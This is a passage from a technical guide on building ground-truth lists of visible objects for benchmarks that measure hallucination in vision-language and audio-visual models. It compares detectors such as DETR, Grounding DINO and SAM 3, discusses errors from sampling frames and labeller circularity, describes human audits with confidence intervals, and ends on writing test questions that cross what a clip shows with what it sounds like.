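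The other names in the query also affect false detections. On 4,400 photographs without people, most of them showing clothes or bags on the forest floor, Grounding DINO drew 3,977 false "person" boxes when "person" was the only name in the query. It drew 1,467 when the query also included five names for belongings. About three quarters of the boxes from the shorter query lay on the belongings. A jacket likely matches "person" when the query contains no better match, though Kim and colleagues consider this explanation unproven. An evaluator should therefore use the same query for every clip and include names of objects the detector is likely to confuse, such as "bin" alongside "suitcase", even if the benchmark has no questions about bins.

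Prompt wording and thresholds need testing as well. On the same images, Grounding DINO's AP for clothes was 4.1 when the prompt was "clothes" and 31.3 when it was "garment". At a threshold of 0.25, GLIP falsely detected a person in all 4,400 photographs, while OWLv2 did so in none.

The query also limits what the detector can find, since it won't report a drum unless the query includes "drum". *PROVE* (2026), a method for writing image prompts, has a vision-language model caption each image and takes the query from the caption. For a hallucination benchmark with free-form captions, a better source is every noun that any tested model used for any clip. This covers every mention that needs a score and treats the models alike.

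Long queries, however, can add false classes to the object set. If a detector has a 0.1% chance of falsely reporting any given absent class in any given frame, then with 500 absent classes, 10 frames and the union rule, the object set gains about five false classes per clip.

The chance of error is also much higher for objects that the picture makes likely. Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MissingBench-Verified*, made 452 pairs of images by editing out one part that an object needs, such as a bicycle's handlebar or a kettle's spout. They then gave three detectors the name of the part. These are the shares of images in which each detector reported it at its default threshold:

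| Detector | Part present | Part removed |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 90.0% | 89.2% |
| OWLv2 | 85.8% | 74.1% |
| YOLOE | 16.6% | 9.5% |

Grounding DINO detected the part about as often when it was missing as when it was present. Its scores for the two groups overlapped almost completely, so changing the threshold would not have helped. A missing handlebar is harder to handle than a missing refrigerator because the rest of the bicycle is still in view, and the detector may draw its box around that instead. But models also tend to hallucinate objects that fit the scene. If an evaluator searches for each object in a model's caption and accepts every detection, the detector may confirm many of the model's hallucinations.

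Some researchers nevertheless rely on one detector to determine both which objects are present and which are absent. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) describes using Grounding DINO this way for a training set of about 27,000 generated images.

### Segmentation models with text prompts

A promptable segmentation model outlines an object instead of drawing a box around it. The outlines add nothing to an object set, but the strongest recent model of this kind, Meta's SAM 3, is unusually good at rejecting prompts for absent objects. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector built on DETR's design.

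SAM 3 takes a short noun phrase, such as "acoustic guitar", and outlines every match in an image or a video of up to 30 seconds. DETR's slots each have to work out what an object is as well as where it is. SAM 3 gives part of this job to a separate presence token, which looks at the whole image:

score of a slot = probability that the phrase is present × probability that the slot matches it, if present

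If the presence token gives "guitar" a probability of 0.1, even a slot with a perfect match scores only 0.1, so a threshold of 0.5 removes it.

The training data also included hard negatives, names of plausible objects that are not in the picture. The SAM 3 team measured their effect with a correlation score for how well the model judges whether an object is in the image, which is all an object set records. Guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 1. Adding 30 hard negatives per image raised the score from 0.44 to 0.68 in a short training run. A fully trained SAM 3 reached 0.82, compared with 0.94 for people.

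This still leaves many errors when the detector runs on many frames. *Fast and Reliable Open-Vocabulary Object Search with Absence Detection from Robot Memory* (2026) reports on searches through a robot's stored images, including some for objects that were absent. When SAM 3 checked every image, it correctly found nothing in 68% of the searches for absent objects. When a caption search first selected the most promising images, the figure was 92.5%, partly because SAM 3 had fewer chances to report an absent object. The union rule for video gives SAM 3 as many chances to make this error as checking every image does.

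The presence token can also cause misses. According to *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (2026), part of the network often responds to things like shadows and transparent objects, but a low presence score then blocks every detection. If evaluators fine-tune SAM 3 on their own classes, the training set needs to include negative examples. According to *SAM3-LoRA* (2026), training only on objects that are present destroys the model's ability to reject absent ones.

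### Current scores, and whether to use DETR

The table below compares DETR with open-vocabulary models. LVIS is a dataset with about 1,200 object classes. SA-Co/Gold, which Meta released with SAM 3, covers a far larger range of phrases and penalises both missed objects and false detections; people score 74.0 on it. The figures for YOLOE-26, VL-DINO and VL-SAM-v3 come from *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026), *VL-DINO* (2026) and *VL-SAM-V3* (2026). The figures for the other open-vocabulary models come from the SAM 3 paper.

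| Model | COCO (AP) | LVIS (AP) | SA-Co/Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR (ResNet-50) | 42.0 | cannot name most classes | – |
| Grounding DINO (small version) | 45.7 | 20.5 | 3.4 |
| OWLv2 (partly trained on LVIS) | 46.1 | 45.5 | 24.5 |
| DINO-X, a successor to Grounding DINO | 56.0 | 52.4 | 22.5 |
| YOLOE-26x | – | 40.6 | – |
| VL-DINO-L | 50.0 | 38.1 | – |
| VL-SAM-v3 (large version) | – | 53.4 | – |
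| SAM 3 | 56.4 | 53.6 | 55.7 |

Only large gaps between these scores are meaningful, because the models were trained on different data and tested on different images. VL-SAM-v3, for example, scores 53.4 on a small part of the LVIS validation set and 43.5 on the full set. SA-Co/Gold also favours SAM 3, whose training data was made by a similar process. The benchmark counts only detections scoring above 0.5, while Grounding DINO normally runs with a threshold of 0.35 or lower.

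Even so, plain DETR is no longer a good default for a new benchmark. SAM 3 beats it by 14 points on COCO without having trained on COCO's labels, and it can also search for objects such as guitars and doors. Papers from November 2026 still build on SAM 3. Its output needs checking, though, because on YouTube videos it scores 50.8 on a version of the same measure, compared with 71.2 for people.

DETR is still useful for reproducing earlier results and for a quick first pass on a benchmark limited to COCO's classes. It needs less compute than SAM 3 because it covers all 80 classes in one pass, while SAM 3 needs a separate query for each phrase. SAM 3 takes about 30 milliseconds per image on an H200, a high-end GPU. At that rate, running one phrase on ten frames from each clip in VGGSound's test set takes 1.3 hours, and running 300 phrases takes up to 16 days. The total time should be much lower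 if the code computes each frame's image features once and reuses them for every phrase.

### Models that name objects without a query

RAM++, the image tagger used in AVHBench, can assign more than 4,000 common tags, including trees, doors and musical instruments. It needs no query, but the evaluator has to filter out tags for scenes, actions and colours. It also gives no boxes, so it is hard to see what led to a tag. "Guitar" might come from a poster on the wall, and "oven" from a kitchen whose oven is out of view.

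A vision-language model can find the objects when given a prompt such as "List every object visible in these frames." Its vocabulary is practically unlimited. Some of these models can also draw boxes, though Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 14.4 on SA-Co/Gold.

Lists from newer models still contain both kinds of error. Luo and colleagues asked five models from 2026 to list all the visible parts of an object, without saying which part mattered. In 10–14% of the original images, the models left out a part that was there. In the edited images, the rate at which they listed the removed part ranged from 20% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) to 49% (MiMo v2.6 Pro).

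An evaluator can also have a vision-language model propose object names and a detector search for them. This gives each detected object a box, but the detector can only search for objects the model named. VL-SAM-v3's score on LVIS falls from 53.4 to 44.8 when the names come from Qwen3-VL instead of the dataset.

### When the labeller and the tested model make the same mistakes

The main objection to vision-language labellers is circularity. If the labeller and the model under test have both learned from web images that kitchens have ovens, both may report an oven in a clip that doesn't show one, and the hallucination counts as correct. Another model that rightly answers "No" to "Is there an oven in the video?" is marked wrong. The measured hallucination rate is therefore too low for models that resemble the labeller.

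One could use a labeller from a different model family, or let several families vote, but the evidence for this is not encouraging. Luo and colleagues gave their 452 edited images to nine models from eight developers and asked whether the removed part was visible. The models wrongly answered yes in 30–60% of cases. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one image would have been expected to mislead all nine, but 73 did. This overlap doesn't prove that shared training data is to blame, because some images are harder than others. Whatever the cause, a vote among the nine would still have put the removed part into the object set for those 73 images.

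Detectors are not fully independent either. Grounding DINO made the same kind of mistake on these images, and fine-tuned Llama 3.2 vision-language models checked many of SAM 3's training labels. DETR has an advantage here because it trained on COCO, which people labeled, although many vision-language models have trained on COCO images too.

Vision-language models are also poor at judging doubtful detections. After the nine models had answered, Luo and colleagues truthfully told them that a detector had not found the part, but between 44% and 85% of the wrong answers stayed wrong.

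Human checks are the better solution. Three annotators who did not know which images were edited answered correctly on 98% of the edited ones. This is a best case, because their answers were also used to decide which images needed another edit, but the models scored much lower. Checking a machine-made list is also much faster than writing one from scratch.

### Human reference captions

An evaluator can avoid detectors by comparing a model's caption with a detailed human-written one. *ARGUS* (Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2025) does this for 500 videos averaging 26 seconds. Its reference captions average 477 words and so mention far more than the one-sentence captions in MSR-VTT.

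GPT-4o compares each sentence of the model's caption with the reference and marks it as supported, contradicted or undetermined. Both contradicted and undetermined sentences count as hallucinations. The score also includes a penalty for describing events in the wrong order. Swapping the captions' roles gives a second score, which measures omissions. Of the 23 models tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest hallucination score, 41%, and a version of InternVL2 had the highest, 80%.

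Like CHAIR, ARGUS assumes that anything unlisted is absent, so it penalizes a true sentence about something the human caption omits as much as a false one. As models get better, their errors about actions fall faster than their errors about visual details. Rawal and colleagues take this as a sign that even strong models invent details, but strong models may also describe real details that the human writer left out. Reporting contradicted and undetermined sentences separately helps to distinguish invented details from real ones missing from the caption.

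GPT-4o was both the judge and one of the tested models, so Rawal and colleagues repeated the scoring with four other judges on 50 videos. The new rankings correlated with the original at 0.92 to 0.97. People agreed with the judge's decisions 91% of the time. These results suggest that the judge compares texts reliably, but they don't settle the circularity objection, because the judge never had to recognise anything in a video. *Beneath the Scores* (2026) includes ARGUS in a set of tests for video agents.

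*Vript* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark Vript-HAL. GPT-4V wrote two reference captions of about 250 words for each clip, based on frames from different moments. People then watched the clips, corrected the hallucinations and added details. To score a model, a program extracts the nouns and verbs from its caption and looks for words with a similar meaning in the reference captions. Precision is the share of the model's words that have a match, and recall is the share of the reference words that the model's caption covers.

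Recall is a useful addition because a model can avoid hallucinations by writing very little. BLIP2 had a precision of 77.9%, slightly above GPT-4V's 77.3%, but its recall was 2.5%, compared with 36.2% for GPT-4V.

The word matching requires a similarity of only 0.5, so a wrong but related object may pass. Negations are also a problem. One reference caption contains the phrase "no other characters in sight", and a program that simply extracts nouns will list "characters" as present.

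Circularity is also hard to rule out in Vript-HAL. GPT-4V drafted the references, and human corrections removed false statements but could not make the references independent of GPT-4V's style. GPT-4V was also one of the tested models, so its own captions may share the references' wording and choice of details. Vriptor, which the same team had trained on GPT-4V's captions of other videos, had the best combined score, 58.3 against GPT-4V's 49.3. Its lead could reflect that training, but it could also come from Vriptor's longer, scene-by-scene captions, which raise recall.

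### Checking claims one at a time

The methods so far decide what a clip shows before they look at a model's answer. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OmniHallu*, reverse the order and need no list. For a video caption, their system works like this:

1. GPT-4.1 splits the caption into short claims, such as "There is a cup on the floor."
2. It turns each claim into a question about the video.
3. Three vision-language models (Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL2.5 and VideoLLaMA3) answer the question.
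4. GPT-5.2 reads their votes and evidence and decides whether the claim is a hallucination.

For claims about objects in still images, Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro replaces the three models. The system can check colours, actions and relations as well as objects, and a word such as "guitar" does not have to be in a fixed vocabulary.

Measured against human labels, it found 75% of the hallucinated claims in video captions, and 79% of the claims it flagged were hallucinations. Its overall score, an average of F1 for hallucinated and correct claims, was 77.1 on video and 83.0 on images. A single model checking the video captions scored 70.1. Much of that improvement comes from GPT-5.2, though, since the score was only 71.8 with GPT-4.1 making the final decision.

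Circularity is a serious concern because all three models that check video claims also wrote some of the captions in the test. Using three models instead of one raised the score from 71.2 to 77.1, so their errors differ to some extent. But Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a majority vote can't correct a mistake all three share.

Checking each new caption costs about $0.12, or $0.05 if a small model handles the easy claims. The system also doesn't check for objects that the caption leaves out.

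### Which labeller suits which evaluation

| Evaluation | Labeller | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing a result based on DETR | DETR with the same weights and settings | keeps the errors of the original |
| Yes/no questions about COCO's 80 classes | a recent detector trained on COCO, with people checking the "No" objects | small objects that the detector misses |
| Yes/no questions about other classes, such as instruments | SAM 3 with one fixed query list, with people checking both "Yes" and "No" objects | false detections of objects that fit the scene |
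| CHAIR scores for free captions | existing visual labels plus SAM 3, searching for the nouns from all tested models | confirms some hallucinations |
| Captions with actions and the order of events | long human captions and a language-model judge, as in ARGUS | counts true details as errors if the reference omits them |
| Colours, relations and other claims that no list covers | claim-by-claim checking, as in OmniHallu | mistakes shared by the checkers and the tested model |
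| Comparing vision-language models from several families | human labels, or detections that people have checked | cost |

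## Missed objects and false detections

Under the union rule, a visible class is left out of the object set only if the detector misses it in every sampled frame, but a single false detection is enough to add a class that the clip never shows. In the kitchen clip, a single frame was enough to add both the bowl and the false suitcase.

### Why visible objects go missing

The sampled frames may simply skip an object. How likely this is depends on the time between frames, Δ = T ÷ N, and on how long the object stays in view. Suppose it appears at a random moment and remains visible for d seconds. The wait until the next sampled frame is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to Δ, and the frame catches the object if the wait is shorter than d. So

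P(sampled) = min(1, d ÷ Δ)

If an object is visible for 0.5 seconds in a ten-second clip, sampling 8 frames gives a spacing Δ of 1.25 seconds and a 40% probability (0.5 ÷ 1.25) that a frame shows the object. With 32 frames, Δ is 0.31 seconds, which is shorter than the time the object is visible, so at least one frame is certain to show it.

| Time in view | 8 frames | 16 frames | 32 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
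| 0.25 s | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| 0.5 s | 40% | 80% | 100% |
| 1 s | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 s | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The formula ignores the ends of the clip. If the whole half-second appearance must fall inside the ten seconds, 8 frames at segment centres have about a 42% chance of catching it. *DETECLAP* runs its detector on 10 frames per video. If those frames are evenly spaced over ten seconds, they miss half of the half-second appearances.

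Frame sampling is rarely the reason a refrigerator is missing from the object set, because refrigerators tend to stay in view for seconds at a time. It matters more for passing cars, objects in short shots and things that someone briefly holds up.

A detector can also miss an object that is visible in the frame, usually because the object is small, blurred or partly hidden. People miss such objects too. When Neuhaus and Hein checked POPE's questions, they found that COCO's annotators had overlooked objects such as people behind glass, chairs behind a tennis player and a thin stripe of carrot in a coleslaw. Researchers train and test detectors on these labels, so published scores overstate how well detectors find small objects. After Penquitt and colleagues added the missing objects to COCO's validation images, the AP of RT-DETR, a faster successor to DETR, fell from 52.4 to 47.2, and Grounding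 DINO's fell from 56.9 to 52.1.

Sometimes the detector finds an object but scores it below the threshold. *Identity-Consistent Aggregation for Video Object Detection* (Deng, Chen and Wu, 2023) shows a cat that scores low because something partly covers it and a squirrel that scores low because of motion blur. *Albireo* (2026), a system for running video detectors on small devices, deals with objects that pass the threshold in one frame and fall below it in the next while still in view. A lower threshold can recover these objects, but not objects that the detector never drew a box around.

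### Where false detections come from

Many false detections occur when a detector mistakes one object for another that looks similar. One version of Deng and colleagues' detector labelled a squirrel as a monkey when the animal was partly hidden and in an unusual pose. Human labels contain similar mistakes. Neuhaus and Hein found that the object was absent from the image in 9.3% of POPE's "Yes" questions. Most of these errors arose because COCO's annotators had confused the object with something similar or related, such as when they labelled a scooter as a motorcycle, parsley as broccoli, and a kite carried over someone's shoulder as an umbrella. A detector trained on such labels may learn the same confusions.

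Detections of objects in pictures or on screens are harder to classify as errors. If a television in the kitchen shows a cat, DETR may report "cat", and whether that is wrong depends on what the benchmark counts as visible. *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers* (Park, Sobolewski and Azizan, 2024) gives a person on a billboard as an example of a truly ambiguous object, for which a low score is appropriate. A score threshold can't reliably separate these cases from real objects, because a sharp photograph of a cat may well score as high as a real cat.

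Reflections raise the same question, since a mirror can show a chair that stands behind the camera. They can also make objects harder to recognise. *Towards Reflected Object Detection* (2024) reports that detectors detected a chair in a mirror but struggled with carrots reflected in a screen, a weaker reflector, and could confuse them with oranges. If the clip also shows the object directly, its reflection doesn't change the object set, which lists each class only once. Evaluators whose clips contain a lot of water or glass can use the test from *Impact of Surface Reflections in Maritime Obstacle Detection* (2024), which runs detectors on the same images before and after painting out the reflections.

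Lower thresholds let in more false detections. Penquitt and colleagues measured this with Grounding DINO on COCO, using only the boxes that did not match COCO's original labels. Some of these boxes pointed to real labelling errors, about two thirds of which were missing objects and most of the rest badly placed boxes in COCO's labels. Without a threshold, the detector's boxes covered 98% of the labelling errors, but only 2% of the boxes pointed to one. At the threshold that best balanced these two measures (the highest F1 score), the boxes covered 51% of the errors, and 38% of the boxes pointed to one.

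Most of the proposed additions were wrong, which is worrying for an evaluator who adds unlabelled objects to an object set in a similar way. But COCO's annotators had already labelled the easy objects, so the detector had to find the ones they had missed. If a clip's only label is "dog barking", many obvious objects are still unlabelled, so a detected refrigerator is much more likely to be real than a proposed addition to COCO.

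### How errors add up over frames

Let r be the probability that the detector reports an object in a frame that shows it, and k the number of sampled frames that show it. If the detector's errors in different frames are independent, it misses the object in all k frames with probability (1 − r)ᵏ. Under the union rule,

recall = 1 − (1 − r)ᵏ

With r = 0.6, recall is 60% for an object that appears in one sampled frame, 84% for two and 97% for four. An object in view for only half a second may not appear in any sampled frame. With 8 frames sampled in ten seconds, it appears in one with probability 0.4, so the detector finds it with probability 0.4 × 0.6, or 24%.

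The same reasoning applies to false detections. If q is the probability that the detector falsely reports a given absent class in a given frame, the probability that the class gets into the object set is

P(false class) = 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

Suppose a clip shows 10 of COCO's 80 classes, so 70 are absent, and the chance q of falsely detecting a given absent class in one frame is 0.001. With 8 frames, each absent class has a 0.8% chance of entering the object set, and the expected number of false classes is 70 × 0.008, or about 0.6. With 32 frames, the chance is 3.15% and the expected number is 2.2. If the detector also finds all 10 real classes, the share of the object set that is correct falls from about 95% to 82%.

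These formulas exaggerate both the benefit and the harm of extra frames, because real errors tend to repeat from frame to frame. If the detector misses a chair in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next, and if it mistakes a black bin for a suitcase, it will probably make that mistake again too.

In an extreme case, the detector might find 60% of objects in every frame and the other 40% in none. The average r is still 0.6, but recall stays at 60% however many frames the evaluator samples. Likewise, if every false detection lasts for the whole clip, the expected number of false classes is 70 × 0.001, or 0.07, whether the evaluator samples 8 frames or 32.

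Real detectors fall between these extremes. *Why Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Thiruvathukal, 2022) measured how consistent detectors are from frame to frame and found values from 83.2% to 97.1% on different sets of real tracking videos, so most detections repeat but a noticeable share do not. Image corrections such as sharpening and WebP compression raised consistency by as much as 5.1%, so even a slight change to the pixels can add or remove a detection.

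False detections are also more common in some classes than others. An average q of 0.001 could mean that the detector almost never falsely detects a bus but often falsely detects a suitcase. The formulas help predict whether a change of settings will raise or lower each type of error. To measure by how much, an evaluator has to build the object set with both settings and compare each version with human labels.

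### How accurate detectors are on video

Video detectors are usually tested on ImageNet VID, which has 30 classes, and scored by mAP, the mean of the AP scores for all classes. Deng and colleagues trained the original DETR for this dataset and ran it on single frames, where it scored 61.8. A modified version without the encoder, in which each slot used only part of the image, scored 76.7. They think the gap may be largely due to DETR's slow training.

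Deng and colleagues' own detector, ClipVID, combines information from 30 frames and scores 84.7. Liu, Karimi Nejadasl and colleagues (2023), in *Objects do not disappear*, reached 91.3 by training a detector based on Deformable DETR to predict how objects will move after each frame it processes. Both groups also report much lower scores for fast-moving objects, and on other kinds of footage the scores fall even further:

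| Test footage | Detector | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet VID, slow objects | ClipVID | 89.9 |
| ImageNet VID, medium-speed objects | ClipVID | 83.9 |
| ImageNet VID, fast objects | ClipVID | 68.5 |
| YouTube-BoundingBoxes | Faster R-CNN | 58.7 |
| YouTube-BoundingBoxes | Liu and colleagues | 59.8 |
| EPIC-KITCHENS-55, kitchens seen in training | Liu and colleagues | 44.9 |
| EPIC-KITCHENS-55, new kitchens | Liu and colleagues | 41.7 |

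The kitchen videos are the most relevant to a cluttered indoor clip. They cover 290 object classes, and the metric counts any box that overlaps the real one by at least 50%, so strict placement requirements do not explain the low scores. Scores from different datasets are not directly comparable, though, because the classes and labels differ.

An object set could be more or less accurate than these figures suggest. All the detectors in the table were trained on footage from the dataset they were tested on, an advantage that a DETR trained on COCO photographs does not have on YouTube clips. But mAP scores every box in every frame, while an object set needs only one correct detection per class in the whole clip. A detector with a mAP of 45 could still find most of the classes in a clip if the objects stay in view long enough.

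### How far to trust the scores

Every threshold relies on confidence scores, so it helps to know how well these match the detector's accuracy. A detector is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of its detections with a score of 0.80 are correct. *Cal-DETR* (2023) measures calibration with D-ECE (detection expected calibration error), which sorts detections into bins by score:

D-ECE = sum over bins of (share of detections in the bin × |precision − average score|)

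Suppose 60% of detections fall in a bin with an average score of 0.9 and a precision of 0.8, and the other 40% fall in a bin with an average score of 0.6 and a precision of 0.4. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.14.

D-ECE can mislead an evaluator who uses it to choose a confidence threshold. Park and colleagues show that it measures only the detections that remain above the threshold, so its score is best near 1.0, where the detector reports almost nothing. AP, by contrast, is best at a threshold near zero. Park and colleagues propose an error measure that is averaged over the real objects and heavily penalises missed ones. By this measure, the best threshold is about 0.3 for several DETR variants and about 0.5 for another, UP-DETR. The official DETR demonstration uses 0.7.

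None of these thresholds is a safe default for an object set. Park and colleagues chose theirs for single images, where a false detection has only one chance to occur. Combining detections from 8 or 32 frames gives false detections many more chances to enter the set, which is a reason to set the threshold higher.

Park and colleagues also derive the formula given earlier for DETR's inflated scores. They add that one slot per object usually has a chance close to 1 of matching a real object, while the remaining slots have a chance close to 0. The inflation is very small at both extremes, so the problem mainly affects uncertain detections, but those are the ones a threshold has to sort.

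The scores also become less informative on unfamiliar images. For each image, Park and colleagues took the average score of all detections above 0.3 and compared it with the detector's actual accuracy on that image. On COCO, the correlation was between 0.46 and 0.54 for four DETR variants. On street scenes with added fog, which look very different from the COCO training images, it fell to between 0.20 and 0.26. A threshold that works well on COCO photographs may therefore work badly on dark or shaky video.

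The best threshold also depends on the detector. *From Pixels to Concepts* tested thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05 on labelled images and chose 0.2 for OWLv2 and 0.15 for YOLO-World, which it then used for its own benchmark. An evaluator can run the same search on the clips set aside for choosing a threshold.

### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest way to reduce false detections is to raise the detector's confidence threshold. This also removes real objects, especially small, blurred or partly hidden ones, which tend to have the lowest scores.

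Separate thresholds for each class lose fewer real objects. If the detector often mistakes bins for suitcases, the evaluator can require 0.90 for "suitcase" and leave "bowl" at 0.70. *From Pixels to Concepts* (2026) searched for the best threshold for each detector, and the same search works for each class if there are enough labelled clips. If only three clips show a suitcase, the best threshold depends mostly on chance, so rare classes should share one threshold.

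An evaluator can also accept a class above one threshold and declare it absent only below a lower one. For *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) needed images without a given object, so they kept only those in which OWLv2 scored the object below 0.1. From these, they collected the images in which a vision-language model still reported the object. People checked 10 of these images for each of 380 classes and found that 5.2% contained the object and another 7.8% were ambiguous.

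Even a very low threshold does not prove absence, but it makes wrong "absent" labels fairly rare. At that threshold, the detector also flags many images that don't contain the object, and the test can't use them. In an object set, classes that score between the two thresholds would count as neither present nor absent, and the evaluator would leave them unscored or have someone check them.

Requiring a detection in at least two frames removes most isolated false detections. In the earlier example with 32 frames and independent errors, it cuts the expected number of false classes from 2.2 to 0.03. It does not remove errors that persist across frames, such as a bin detected as a suitcase throughout the clip.

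Requiring detection in at least two frames lowers recall most for objects that are in view only briefly. With a per-frame recall of r = 0.6, recall falls from 97% to 82% for an object in four sampled frames, from 84% to 36% for one in two frames, and from 60% to zero for one in a single frame. If 8 frames are sampled evenly over ten seconds, an object visible for two seconds will appear in at least one frame but has only a 60% chance of appearing in two.

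Tracking can reduce this loss by linking detections of the same object across frames. *A semi-supervised self-training method to develop assistive intelligence* (2021), which analyses bridge inspection videos, accepts a weak detection if the same object appears in a pair of earlier frames. Requiring two frames instead of one makes a single false detection less likely to spread. *Albireo* keeps an object recently detected with confidence for at most two consecutive frames without a new detection. Keeping objects for five or eight frames lowered accuracy because old boxes stayed on screen after they were no longer correct.

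A box carried over from an earlier frame does little harm to an object set, since its class is already in the set. But if frames with carried-over boxes count towards the two-frame requirement, a single false detection can meet it, so only frames with a new detection should count.

Averaging a track's scores over the whole clip is also risky. Fiastre, Yang and Schmid (2025) warn in *CaptionFormer* that whole-video scores can be inaccurate for objects that appear in only a few frames, so they score each short segment separately. The bowl in the kitchen clip, for example, scores 0.64 and 0.83 in two frames, but its average over all 8 frames is 0.18 if the other six count as zero.

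A second detector can confirm what the first one finds. If each finds 90% of the objects and their misses are independent, requiring both to agree lowers recall to 81%. Accepting a class from either one raises recall to 99% but keeps the false detections of both. With three such detectors, a majority vote would find 97%. *Detecting and Mitigating Insertion Hallucination in Video-to-Audio Generation* (2025) combines three audio detectors in this general way to find unwanted speech and music in generated soundtracks, and requires each segment to last at least 0.2 seconds. Combining detectors helps less if they make the same mistakes, which is likely if they trained on the same images.

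Having people check the doubtful detections loses the least recall. Someone who looks at the two frames where the detector reported the kitchen clip's bowl and suitcase can keep the bowl and remove the suitcase in a few seconds, which no threshold or voting rule can do reliably. These checks don't recover objects the detector missed, so the evaluator still needs to measure how many there are.

### Auditing the object set

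An audit compares the object set with human labels on a random sample of clips. The evaluator should first fix all the detector's settings, and should not reuse the clips that helped to choose the thresholds, because the results on those would look too good. The procedure is:

1. Draw clips at random from the evaluation set.
2. Write down what counts as visible, including rules for pictures, screens and reflections.
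3. Have two people watch each full video separately, with the freedom to pause and replay it. For every class, each person marks "present", "absent" or "unclear", without seeing the detector's output.
4. Have them settle their disagreements together while looking at the video. Classes that remain unclear drop out of the calculation.
5. Recheck the classes that the detector reported but neither person marked.
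6. Compute precision and recall for each class, with confidence intervals.

The labellers need to watch the full video because they would otherwise miss objects that appear only between the sampled frames. For their rules, they can draw on *PhysCount* (2026), which tests whether models count real objects or just their appearances. It treats an object behind glass as real and its mirror image on the glass as a reflection, and puts pictures on posters and televisions in neither group. A hallucination benchmark may use a different rule, such as counting a cat on a television as visible, but it has to apply the same rule to the labels and to the models' answers.

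Hiding the detector's output from annotators matters because people tend to agree with suggestions. Penquitt and colleagues had annotators classify the same objects with and without a proposed class. For COCO's kitchen objects, the share of votes for the proposed class was 16.8 percentage points higher when annotators saw the proposal. The difference was 4.5 points for animals, and there was no such effect for KITTI's street scenes.

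The recheck in step 5 is still necessary because people also overlook objects. Even after several rounds of annotation, Penquitt and colleagues' improved COCO labels lacked 6.1% of the visible objects. The evaluator can limit the bias by mixing invented classes with the detector's, so that labellers cannot assume every suggestion is right. Objects that both the people and the detector missed remain uncounted, which makes the measured recall slightly too high.

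Neuhaus and Hein used a similar procedure for POPE's images, with two labellers, a joint decision and an "ambiguous" category. They put 13.8% of the "Yes" questions and 4.3% of the "No" questions in that category. Typical cases were whether a teddy bear is a "bear" and whether an airport vehicle is a "car". Written rules can settle many such cases in advance.

For each class, the two measures are

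precision = clips where the class is both detected and visible ÷ clips where it is detected

recall = clips where the class is both detected and visible ÷ clips where it is visible

Suppose the labellers check 200 clips and find a chair in 50 of them. The detector reports a chair in 44 clips, including 40 of those 50. Its precision is 40/44, or 91%, and its recall is 40/50, or 80%.

Fifty clips leave a lot of room for chance, so the recall needs an interval. The Wilson interval, which Penquitt and colleagues use for their rates of missing objects, works well for small samples. For a share p out of n cases, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

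(p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

With p = 0.8 and n = 50, z² is 3.84, and the calculation goes as follows:

- The centre is (0.8 + 0.0384) ÷ 1.0768 = 0.779.
- The margin is 1.96 × √(0.0032 + 0.00038) ÷ 1.0768 = 0.109.
- The interval runs from 0.67 to 0.89.

The detector may therefore find between 67% and 89% of the chairs. The same formula gives 79% to 96% for precision. With four times as many chair clips and the same recall, the recall interval would narrow to 74–85%. A simpler formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p) ÷ n), fails when the detector makes no errors in the sample. If the detector finds 20 chairs out of 20, that formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson formula gives 84% to 100%.

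Rare classes are the main difficulty. If suitcases appear in 1% of clips, a random sample of 200 will include about two clips with suitcases, which is too few to estimate precision or recall reliably. For precision, the evaluator can draw extra clips from those where the detector reported a suitcase. This doesn't work for recall, because the missed suitcases are in the other clips. The practical choice is to combine the rare classes and report one recall figure for the group.

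Combined figures need a different interval, because errors within a clip are related. A dark clip may cause the detector to miss a chair, a cup and a bottle together, and the Wilson formula would treat these as three independent misses. The evaluator can instead use a bootstrap, which involves drawing 200 clips at random from the 200 in the audit, allowing repeats, recomputing the figure, and doing this a few thousand times. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. If two people each label all 200 clips at five minutes per clip, the labelling takes about 33 hours of work in total, plus the time to settle disagreements.

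## Writing test questions from visible objects and sounds

An object set describes only the picture, but audio-visual models also process the soundtrack, and either input can cause errors about the other. A model may report barking because a silent dog is on screen, or report a visible dog because one is barking off screen. To test for both errors, an evaluator needs to know what is audible in each clip as well as what is visible.

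### Joining objects and sounds

Sound labels name events, so the evaluator first translates each label into the object that makes the sound. "Dog barking" becomes "dog" and "male speech" becomes "person". "Wind noise" has no visible source, so it drops out. If V is the object set and A is the set of audible sources, each class falls into one of four groups:

```
seen and heard   = V ∩ A
seen but silent  = V − A
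heard but unseen = A − V
neither          = all other classes
```

Each group gives different answers to the same two questions, as this table shows for a dog:

| | Dog audible | Dog not audible |
|---|---|---|
| Dog visible | "Is the dog visible?" Yes. "Is the dog making a sound?" Yes. | "Is the dog visible?" Yes. "Is the dog making a sound?" **No.** |
| Dog not visible | "Is the dog visible?" **No.** "Is the dog making a sound?" Yes. | "Is the dog visible?" No. "Is the dog making a sound?" No. |

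The answers in bold are the most revealing because the picture and the soundtrack suggest different answers. A model that relies on the picture may report barking when a dog is visible but silent, and a model that relies on the soundtrack may report seeing a dog that is barking off screen. The evaluator still needs questions whose correct answer is "Yes", since a model that always answered "No" would get both bold answers right.

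The evaluator should ask about silence only for classes that can make a recognisable sound, such as dogs, cars, phones and guitars, because these are sometimes silent and sometimes not. A model can correctly answer that a chair is silent without using the audio.

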